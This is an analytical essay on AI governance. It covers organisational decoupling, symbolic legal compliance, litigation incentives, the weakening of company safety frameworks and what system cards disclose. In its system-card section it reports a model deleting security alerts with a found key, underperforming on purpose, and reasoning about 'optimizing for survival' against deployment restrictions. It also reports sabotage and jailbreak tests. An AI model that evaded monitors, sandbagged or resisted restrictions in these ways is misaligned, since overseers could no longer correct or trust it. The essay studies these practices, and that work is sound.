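Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. A company with the expected structure gains legitimacy and resources. But the structure then clashes with practical demands, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different rules conflict. Close inspection would expose the mismatch, so managers inspect less, leave professionals to sort things out informally, and let the official structure drift away from daily practice. They called this decoupling.

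This can happen without anyone lying. Staff assume that colleagues are doing their jobs, and often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. But organisations tend to ignore or play down awkward data. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals "try to ignore information on cure rates" and that schools play down measures of achievement. These were illustrations in a theoretical paper, which did not measure how common the practice was.

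Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, the separation of formal rules from daily work, mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge, as in research and development units. They expected less of it at car makers, because customers and governments can inspect each car. AI models fall somewhere in between, since anyone can test whether a model writes working code, but few people can tell whether it would deceive its developer. Decoupling should therefore be strongest for alignment risk. The theory also predicts that companies' frameworks would grow more alike while their practices stayed different, and that companies would count completed reviews more readily than the dangers those reviews missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published unflattering test results, which is evidence against a strong version of the theory, although both companies choose what to publish.

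### When courts accept the symbols

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a related theory about law, which *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out in stages. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not settle what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers treated the ban as a risk of lawsuits. They reduced that risk with written policies, diversity offices and grievance procedures, which other employers copied. Employees then took complaints first to company staff, who applied the law as the company understood it.

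Companies in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. Judges first mentioned an employer's procedures in their opinions, later treated them as evidence on whether discrimination had occurred, and in some cases accepted their mere presence as enough. The Supreme Court encouraged this in 1998, when it gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the company's procedure.

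Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that such structures became symbols of compliance inside organisations before they influenced judges. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better in cases where judges inferred fair treatment from the structures without examining them. This is a correlation, and some of those employers may have had stronger cases.

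The theory has other weak points. Edelman relies on "legal consciousness", the shared beliefs through which people understand the law, but Susan Silbey, who helped develop the concept, later recommended abandoning it. Structures can also do good. Waldman grants that a fair complaints procedure helps victims when a company takes it seriously, and that the threat of a large fine can make executives listen to compliance staff. An outsider reading a written policy can't easily tell whether it is a symbol or the start of a change, so a test of the theory needs a separate measure of conduct.

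California's suit against OpenAI may test Edelman's theory. If OpenAI cites its frameworks and committees as proof of care, the judge could accept their existence as sufficient or examine what they did before the Hugging Face hack. In Europe, the Code's presumption in favour of companies that adopt its listed roles is already a mild form of deference. The presumption covers who is responsible for a risk, but not whether the risk is acceptable. The theory suggests regulators will blur this distinction over time.

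### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

Privacy law offers the closest comparison, since technology companies were also asked to build a vague public value into their products. In 1994 a study of seven American companies found that few gave privacy any attention. Bamberger and Mulligan (2011), in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, reported a large change after interviewing chief privacy officers whom colleagues in the field regarded as leaders. These officers treated legal rules as a minimum and described their work as keeping customers' trust. They attributed the change to an active Federal Trade Commission, laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches, and pressure from journalists and campaigners.

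Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function* reports that the research grew to almost a hundred interviews in five countries. Privacy officers had most power in Germany and the United States. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (first published in 2015), both countries had fairly ambiguous rules. Rules in France and Spain were more detailed, and companies there leaned towards compliance processes. Ambiguity seems to have given committed officers room to do more than the law demanded, whereas Edelman's theory treats it as an opening for evasion. The most successful officers had access to the board and placed privacy staff inside business units.

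*Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) drew on interviews with forty technologists and lawyers. Most equated privacy with giving users notice or with encrypting data. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company. Few engineers recalled meeting one-on-one with a privacy professional to discuss their work. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

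The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because an officer can have real power in the boardroom while an engineer at the same company has never heard of the policy. The samples also limit both studies. Bamberger and Mulligan chose admired officers, who had reason to describe their programmes well. Waldman found participants partly through their friends and at conferences, and warned against generalising from them. Later work made Waldman more pessimistic. According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars assess one another's work, Waldman's subsequent book drew on 125 interviews over four years and found that companies constrained their privacy staff and used their work for other purposes. In an interview with TeachPrivacy, Waldman called internal governance itself flawed, because companies co-opt even staff who care.

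But Waldman's 2018 interviews also suggested that companies did better at building privacy into design after strong intervention by regulators. That agrees with what the privacy officers said about the Federal Trade Commission, and it is probably the most useful finding for AI policy. The comparison is imperfect because alignment researchers often work much closer to the product than privacy officers do, and some help to train the model. At an AI company, the lawyers may be the ones further from the product, so a good test is whether a legal duty ever changes a training run or an evaluation. A later section covers interviews with AI staff that are directly relevant to this.

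### What gets written down

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails, chat messages and test results. Attorney–client privilege exempts confidential communications that a client makes to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this privilege to employees who answer questions from company lawyers, but not to the underlying facts. An engineer who tells a lawyer about an altered log can keep that conversation private, but still has to testify about the log. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation.

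That second protection can be narrow. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's outside lawyers hired a security firm to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report, because the bank would have commissioned something very similar even without the threat of a lawsuit. Ordinary alignment evaluations would not be protected either, since developers run them before every major launch. Copying in a lawyer does not make them privileged. Protection may be weaker still in Europe, where the EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. It is unsettled whether the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could rely on that ruling.

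Suppose a researcher writes a memo warning that a monitor misses one kind of tampering. If the company repairs the monitor, the memo is evidence of care. If an executive accepts the risk and records sensible reasons, the company at least has a decision it can try to defend. But if nobody acts and the flaw later causes harm, the memo proves that the company knew. Ford faced punitive damages over the Pinto after its own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which was reduced to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

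A company that intends to fix what it finds has little to fear from such memos, but one that expects to leave problems unfixed has a reason not to write them, or not to look for problems at all. Courts can penalise a company for destroying records once it can foresee a lawsuit, but it usually risks nothing by never creating them.

Unlike Ford, AI developers have systems that record much of their own conduct. Anthropic could search past transcripts for signs of escape because the transcripts already existed. Lawyers worried about litigation therefore have less influence over the raw evidence than over its analysis, including whether anyone runs the search and whether the result is written down or only mentioned in a meeting. SB 53 and the EU Code counter the lawyers' caution by requiring written assessments, and a company that wants to show its public statements were reasonable needs records.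 If fear of litigation outweighs these reasons to keep records, outsiders should see vaguer reports after each lawsuit, and investigators should find raw logs of problems that nobody wrote up.

### The case for keeping research separate

Researchers may be franker when their findings are not compliance documents. A researcher writing for colleagues can call a test worthless or guess at an explanation that turns out to be wrong, while someone drafting for a regulator has to consider how each sentence would read in court. Alignment research needs a lot of this candour and guesswork because early signs of trouble are usually ambiguous. Lawyers who review every draft might also slow the work or steer it away from awkward questions, as current and former Meta employees have alleged the company's lawyers did.

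Other industries have deliberately protected candour about safety problems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others in aviation, and the regulator generally does not use them to punish the people who file them. In 2005 Congress gave certain hospital safety analyses similar legal protection. SB 53 offers no comparable protection for candid research inside a company.

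Without one, a memo kept from the lawyers escapes their editing but also loses any chance of privilege, so a plaintiff can obtain the frank document that separation was meant to encourage. Separation can also leave the compliance team unaware of research findings, so that it signs a statement the company's own evidence contradicts. From outside, this would look much like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Separation makes most sense where researchers write freely and a named person has the job, and the technical skill, to spot which findings the lawyers need.

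### Rival predictions

| Theory | What outsiders should find if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines and internal audit | Staff outside research delay or change launches, and boards act on audit findings | Every role is filled, but no decision ever changes |
| Decoupling | Frameworks grow alike while practices differ, and companies track reviews more than results | Companies measure and publish their own safety failures |
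| Symbolic compliance | Courts and regulators accept committees and policies as proof of care | Judges ask what the committees actually did |
| Empowered officers | Safety or compliance leaders have access to the board, and engineers can describe what they changed | Engineers do not know the rules or the people responsible for them |
| Fear of litigation | Reports grow vaguer after lawsuits, and known problems go unwritten | Candid reporting continues despite lawsuits |
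| Separation | Research documents are franker than compliance documents, and serious findings still reach the lawyers | Both are equally guarded, or findings stay with the researchers |

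## What company safety frameworks say, and how they have changed

SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so each company had to decide which of its promises the rule would cover. Anthropic decided first, in December 2025, when it put its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Documents like these are fairly good evidence of who is supposed to do what and how promises changed once some became binding, but much weaker evidence of what people do under the pressure of a launch.

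### Anthropic's two documents

The two documents cover different risks. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage or loss of control. In March 2026 Anthropic added a first set of risk tiers for harmful manipulation, according to a changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Williams and Freund, who assessed the February rewrite of the policy for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and all mention of cyber operations without explaining why. Only the compliance framework therefore has a category for cyberattacks, although all four incidents Anthropic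 found in its transcripts happened in cybersecurity tests.

Both documents deal with alignment risk, but the voluntary policy can cover harm that SB 53 does not. The policy's threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. SB 53 requires harm to result from a single incident, which this kind of harm might never do, so the policy covers part of what the law's definition leaves out.

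Anthropic makes a fairly modest commitment on this risk. It will describe in its Risk Reports what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how large it thinks the risk is. A separate column of recommendations for the whole industry sets a more demanding standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage. That argument would probably draw on code review, limits on what models can reach, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

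Anthropic has changed thresholds in its voluntary policy first and in its legally binding compliance framework afterward. It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and revised the framework's risk tiers six days later. It changed the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May and the framework's on 8 June. In July it changed the policy's automated-research threshold, and the framework's followed sixteen days later. This order suggests that compliance staff follow the technical staff's lead, although the same people may draft both texts. Anthropic can also loosen the binding framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within thirty days. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers could not check its published summary of the changes.

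### Approval and review at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy concentrates decisions in the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who both approve each Risk Report. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in unclear cases, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of breaches. Under the EU Code's preferred arrangement, a monitoring executive runs neither research nor products. Anthropic's chief executive oversees the research and products that create the risk, and the policy doesn't bar the officer from running research. The policy names nobody who clearly fits the monitoring role, though Anthropic may have assigned it in another document. The policy also doesn't name a lawyer or compliance officer.

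The two are subject to some checks. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. It also decides whether to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that oversees the company. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a wider reporting procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. An engineer who finds an altered log and isn't sure what it means could use this procedure.

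A Risk Report must have an outside review if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. It must also have one if the Trust asks, a power the Trust gained in April 2026. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They may publish anything except confidential material. METR had less freedom when it reviewed the misalignment section, because Anthropic held a veto.

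The policy requires more public disclosure about internal use than SB 53, under which companies send confidential summaries to the state. A Risk Report must cover an unreleased model if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. At a minimum, that includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within thirty days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks, but it makes that decision itself and so determines when the thirty days start.

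In July Anthropic narrowed internal access to its unredacted Risk Reports. It had shared them with all staff who hold regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic cites its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. Both reasons are reasonable, but fewer employees can now notice if a public claim does not match the full report.

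### A release decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if evaluators find that it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. By then, the Safety Advisory Group has already approved a threat model, an account of how this capability could lead to severe harm. The group then considers whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI needs protections against misuse before it releases the model. It also needs protections against misalignment before it uses the model on a large scale in-house, because a model with these skills might get around a sandbox or a monitor.

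The group only advises, so the executives responsible for research and products make the final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, but readers cannot tell from a framework how often leadership has overruled the group or how often the committee has objected.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds to this process by requiring the company to document why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would fail. It also has the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. That board and the Safety and Security Committee see material changes to the framework, and the legal function determines which changes the text needs. OpenAI's lawyers have authority over the framework's text but not over models. On paper, this is still a clearer role in safety governance than Anthropic's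 voluntary policy gives Anthropic's lawyers.

OpenAI's legal document, the governance framework, also gives alignment risk more prominence than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework classes deception of overseers, long autonomous action and deliberate underperformance on tests as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet track against thresholds. These categories still carry some consequences. For example, if a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI must find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. The governance framework lists loss of control as one of four main risks and divides it into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier when it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. It reaches the third when such monitoring can no longer rule out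 that it is escaping human control.

OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so they may not commit the company to much. But the EU Code requires signatories to assess loss of control, and OpenAI's compliance text now covers this risk in a way its own policy did not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers had added sections on misalignment during 2025, so law was not the only influence.

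| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | The most severe, such as threats to human existence | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Alignment risk | A threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Mostly research categories | Loss of control, in three tiers |
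| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and Trust if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Written justification, informed by the same group |
| Outside review | Compulsory in two situations | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts |
| Internal use | Models whose risks significantly exceed earlier ones | Safeguards for large-scale use at High cyber capability | "In some cases", for models that circumvent oversight |
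| Changes to the text | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves | Safety Advisory Group can recommend them | Safety, security, compliance and legal heads can propose them, and the legal function oversees the process |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind once named three councils in its Frontier Safety Framework but later replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell from the text who judges a model's risk. Zhu, who compared successive versions of company frameworks, counted this as a weakening. Companies explained changes to governance worse than any other kind. They did not fully identify 78% of these changes in their own accounts, so outsiders have to compare the texts line by line to find out who holds a responsibility.

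In its February 2025 framework, Meta's instruction for a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe was "Do not release". In the April 2026 replacement, the instruction is "Deploy with mitigations", a change Meta disclosed in its log. The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, after which release might have been possible. In March 2025, Meta had already replaced the original file without announcing it or changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones already available.

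xAI has revised its framework four times and never published an account of what changed. It issued a version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, under a new title close to the statute's own term for such a document. That version set a numerical limit for deploying a model: it had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty. The limit was precise but very lenient. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general commitment to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.

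METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, offers text that a company can copy if it wants a fuller division of responsibility. It has separate roles for oversight, ownership, support and assurance. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53, and adds a section on risk reports for internal use. METR warns that the template is not state of the art and would not, in its view, reduce risks to acceptable levels. Many companies could adopt the same text while working differently, so similar wording in their frameworks is poor evidence of similar practice.

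### Promises to pause

METR found that company frameworks commonly include conditions for halting deployment. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic made a broad commitment to pause training or delay a release whenever its models were advancing faster than its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. It softened this commitment in October 2024. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures. The policy's changelog did not mention this change.

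Other parts of the promise lasted longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also required the company to pause training in some circumstances if security was not ready, and mentioned deleting a model's weights.

The February 2026 rewrite removed these commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore promises to delay a highly capable model only in particular circumstances. One is that it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic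 risk is contained. Another is that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause at any other time.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and warmed to it after a closer reading. They still think it makes a dangerous deployment more likely. A company that broke an explicit promise to pause would face scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but it would provoke much less reaction if it concluded in a Risk Report that the danger was too high and defended deployment anyway. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

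Anthropic's other justification for the rewrite, as Williams and Freund relate it, was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest, weaker promise to one the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and they value the Risk Reports and published safety goals that came with the rewrite. Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest small additions, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level.

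That assessment seems fair about the text, but its value depends on whether Risk Reports ever change a decision. They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency. OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. Experts disagreed about the new framework, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it. OpenAI still promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its highest risk level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards.

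### How much companies disclose when they revise

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because, it said, companies would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". Its argument that the law stops companies from quietly weakening their commitments depends on two duties, to follow their frameworks and to publish any material change with reasons. Neither duty stops a company from weakening a promise openly. The duty to follow a framework also doesn't cover the voluntary policy that Anthropic rewrote in February, because Anthropic had already separated that policy from its SB 53 framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to what Anthropic tells the public about the policy.

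Zhu tested how much readers could learn from companies' own accounts of their revisions. Zhu divided the frameworks into individual commitments, 710 entries in all, and traced them across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies. Eight of the pairs came with some account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes in those eight pairs, the account left out which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. For 30% of the changes, it gave no useful indication.

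Anthropic explained its February rewrite in more than 14,000 words and discussed the pause commitment openly, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic discloses changes more fully when it publishes a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, as it has for each revision since. The redline of the April 2026 version marked all five material changes, while the prose summaries published with it omitted one and were vague about another.

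Companies also explained their retreats less well than their improvements. They did not fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This roughly fits the decoupling theory, which predicts that companies will display what they add and talk less about what they loosen. But companies failed to mention the two kinds of change at all at similar rates, about 33% and 30%. They seem to mention the general subject of a retreat but leave out its direction, which could be evasive or just careless.

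The coding also has a weakness. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The general pattern held across several rounds of checking, but the coders often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial.

On this evidence, SB 53 has not made revisions much easier to follow. The share of changes that companies did not fully identify was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Zhu does not draw a causal conclusion from so few cases, and proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. This would take companies little work and let a compliance officer or an outside auditor check each promise against the previous version.

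Anthropic has since argued for much stronger rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal in which the company called for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and regular risk reports, and argued that transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic also opposed federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as those it proposed. The proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's earlier criticism that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

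### Did legal liability weaken the promises?

Because a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers may prefer "we will test regularly" to "we will test every three months". If the risk of fines explains why promises weaken, they should weaken mainly after they become binding, and binding documents should be vaguer than voluntary ones. But competition and technical uncertainty may have weakened the promises anyway, in which case much of the weakening should happen before the promises become binding and should affect voluntary documents too.

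The timing suggests that competition and uncertainty explain the changes better than regulation does. Across all twelve pairs of versions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. At OpenAI, 30 of 32 changes to existing commitments in April 2025 were of this kind, five months before the governor signed the bill. These percentages probably overstate the decline a little, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the overall share is 70%. However, companies could see regulation coming, so some lawyers may have asked for looser wording before any statute applied.

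The reasons companies gave mostly concern rivals. This is explicit in Anthropic's collective action argument and OpenAI's clause about competitors' safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider competitors' models when deciding on deployment. These stated reasons are only partly reliable evidence, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it was weakening a safety promise for fear of fines. But fear of fines would not explain why the provisions depend on what rivals do.

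The threshold for automated research shows the technical uncertainty most clearly. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, based on AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July.

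After the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic says, plausibly, that the idea has been difficult to turn into a measurable test. The revisions were also convenient for the company, because crossing the threshold activates its promises to delay and can make outside review compulsory, and a higher threshold postpones both.

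Anthropic had trouble keeping some of its precise commitments, even though no law enforced them. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small breaches. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also decided to track compliance better. The prospect of publicly admitting a breach may have been enough to prompt these changes without the threat of fines.

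The law does seem to have caused a few changes. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires an assessment at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have relaxed its schedule to match the legal minimum.

Anthropic's commitments on security audits also moved from its old voluntary policy into its binding compliance framework, and lost much of their detail. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected independent validation of risk assessments, sampling of security controls, and attacks by testers with a record in recognised competitions. Zhu traced these commitments to the compliance framework, where Anthropic states more generally that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

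xAI's deleted honesty limit could be a third case, but it fits the theory less neatly. The EU Code asks for "clear and measurable thresholds", as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets out in its comparison of frameworks with the Code. A company that dropped a number to reduce its exposure under SB 53 could make itself more vulnerable in Europe. Google DeepMind had already removed a number in September 2025, before SB 53 existed as law. Its threshold for automated research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the new text referred only to "historical rates".

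The binding rules also seem to have led companies to make more commitments. By Zhu's counts, companies added 52 commitments in the six revisions before SB 53 took effect and 121 in the six after it. Meta accounts for 57 of the later ones, so the total is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and a new commitment may be trivial. Still, Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six in April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general shift toward vaguer commitments. The fine under SB 53 is also small for companies of this size, which limits how far fear of it could explain a revision.

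Competition and uncertainty explain more of the weakening than liability does. The law more clearly changed which document a promise appears in. OpenAI split its documents three months after the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. The timing doesn't prove that the accusation caused the split, and the EU Code gave OpenAI another reason to write a compliance document. But OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and like Anthropic, it can now set a higher standard in a voluntary document without necessarily making it a legal duty. A researcher who wants an ambitious commitment can propose it for that document, where lawyers have less reason to object but regulators have less power to enforce it.

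## What system cards and reports to regulators document

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do with any model it builds. Outsiders depend on the company's own reports to learn what its researchers found in a particular model. Alignment researchers supply much of the evidence for these reports. Lawyers have good reason to read the drafts, because regulators, customers and investors can later hold the company to the text. Most of this information appears in four kinds of document, which differ greatly in who reads them and what the company can leave out.

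| Document | Main readers | Required content | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Customers, researchers, journalists | Basic facts about the model and, from large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, if it describes and justifies the cuts |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office | A detailed case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with the evidence | Only what national security laws require it to withhold |
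| Internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Whatever it leaves out of the summary, since the law lists no contents |
| Risk factors in a securities filing | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Material risks to the investment | Anything that is not material to investors |

### System cards as legal documents

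Developers published system cards for years before any law required them. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) now requires a "transparency report" no later than the release of a new frontier model. Developers can comply by including the required information in a system card or model card.

The law sets a low minimum. A developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its own framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. The law encourages but does not require companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

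None of these items is an alignment test. A company must summarise its assessment of loss of control if its framework calls for one. But a company whose framework treats deception as a research topic, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly does, could probably comply while saying very little about deception. Most of the alignment content in system cards is therefore voluntary.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The card includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception and sabotage. In the sabotage tests, Apollo told the model to compromise another model, for instance by inserting a hidden backdoor. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and beat a baseline set by human machine-learning practitioners. Its rate of covert deception was low and similar to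 that of earlier models. But it sometimes did worse than it could on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases it wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

OpenAI also cautioned that the scores indicate only that the model can carry out sabotage in a simple setting, because the tasks were short and sandboxed and the model was following instructions. They do not indicate whether it would try to, or whether it could hide the attempt from realistic monitoring. Apollo warned that the gains may weaken any safety argument that relies on a model being unable to do harm. SB 53 requires almost none of these disclosures.

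The card gives less detail about OpenAI's own use of the model than about misuse. On misuse, OpenAI reported that its testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one safeguard and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeated it on every one of a set of test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI also published error rates for its automated monitors. On misalignment, it reported that it monitors all internal use of its coding models through its standard tools, and that the results suggest a low tendency to misbehave. It did not publish how many transcripts it had checked, what it had found in them or how often the monitor misses something. The card also lacks some routine legal items, namely a list of supported languages and contact details, although OpenAI may publish these elsewhere on its site.

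Where a company reports a finding can affect who sees it. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-5.3-Codex had to break into a network without setting off too many alarms. It tripped the alarms, found a key to the alert system in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI reported this as evidence of hacking skill, so a reader who turned only to the alignment findings would miss it. That classification is reasonable, since the exercise called for evading defences, but an alignment researcher might also want to know whether the model would delete alerts when nobody had asked it to evade anything.

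Anthropic publishes more about alignment and spreads it over more documents. Its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results on false claims of finished work and on covert side tasks, which go well beyond what SB 53 requires. Anthropic argues its case more fully in its Risk Reports. In the February 2026 report, it first gave reasons to expect little sabotage, including experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned research model. It then described the results of its alignment assessment, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals but found limited misalignment in particular contexts.

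The August report covered some embarrassing lapses, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one by one. Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and unmonitored agents at one point had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misconduct. SB 53 does not clearly require a company to publish any of these lapses. That Anthropic published them is some evidence that companies don't document only what flatters them, though outsiders can't tell which lapses a company has left out.

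### Late and missing reports

In 2025, a company could release a major model without a safety report and face only criticism. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

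SB 53 would treat these cases differently. It does not exempt a release just for being experimental. A developer may share a model with outsiders without a report only if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Google could not easily have claimed that for a product open to the public. Whether GPT-4.1 needed a report would depend on whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning, not on whether OpenAI considered it a frontier model. If Grok 4 exceeded that threshold, publishing its report weeks after release would break the law.

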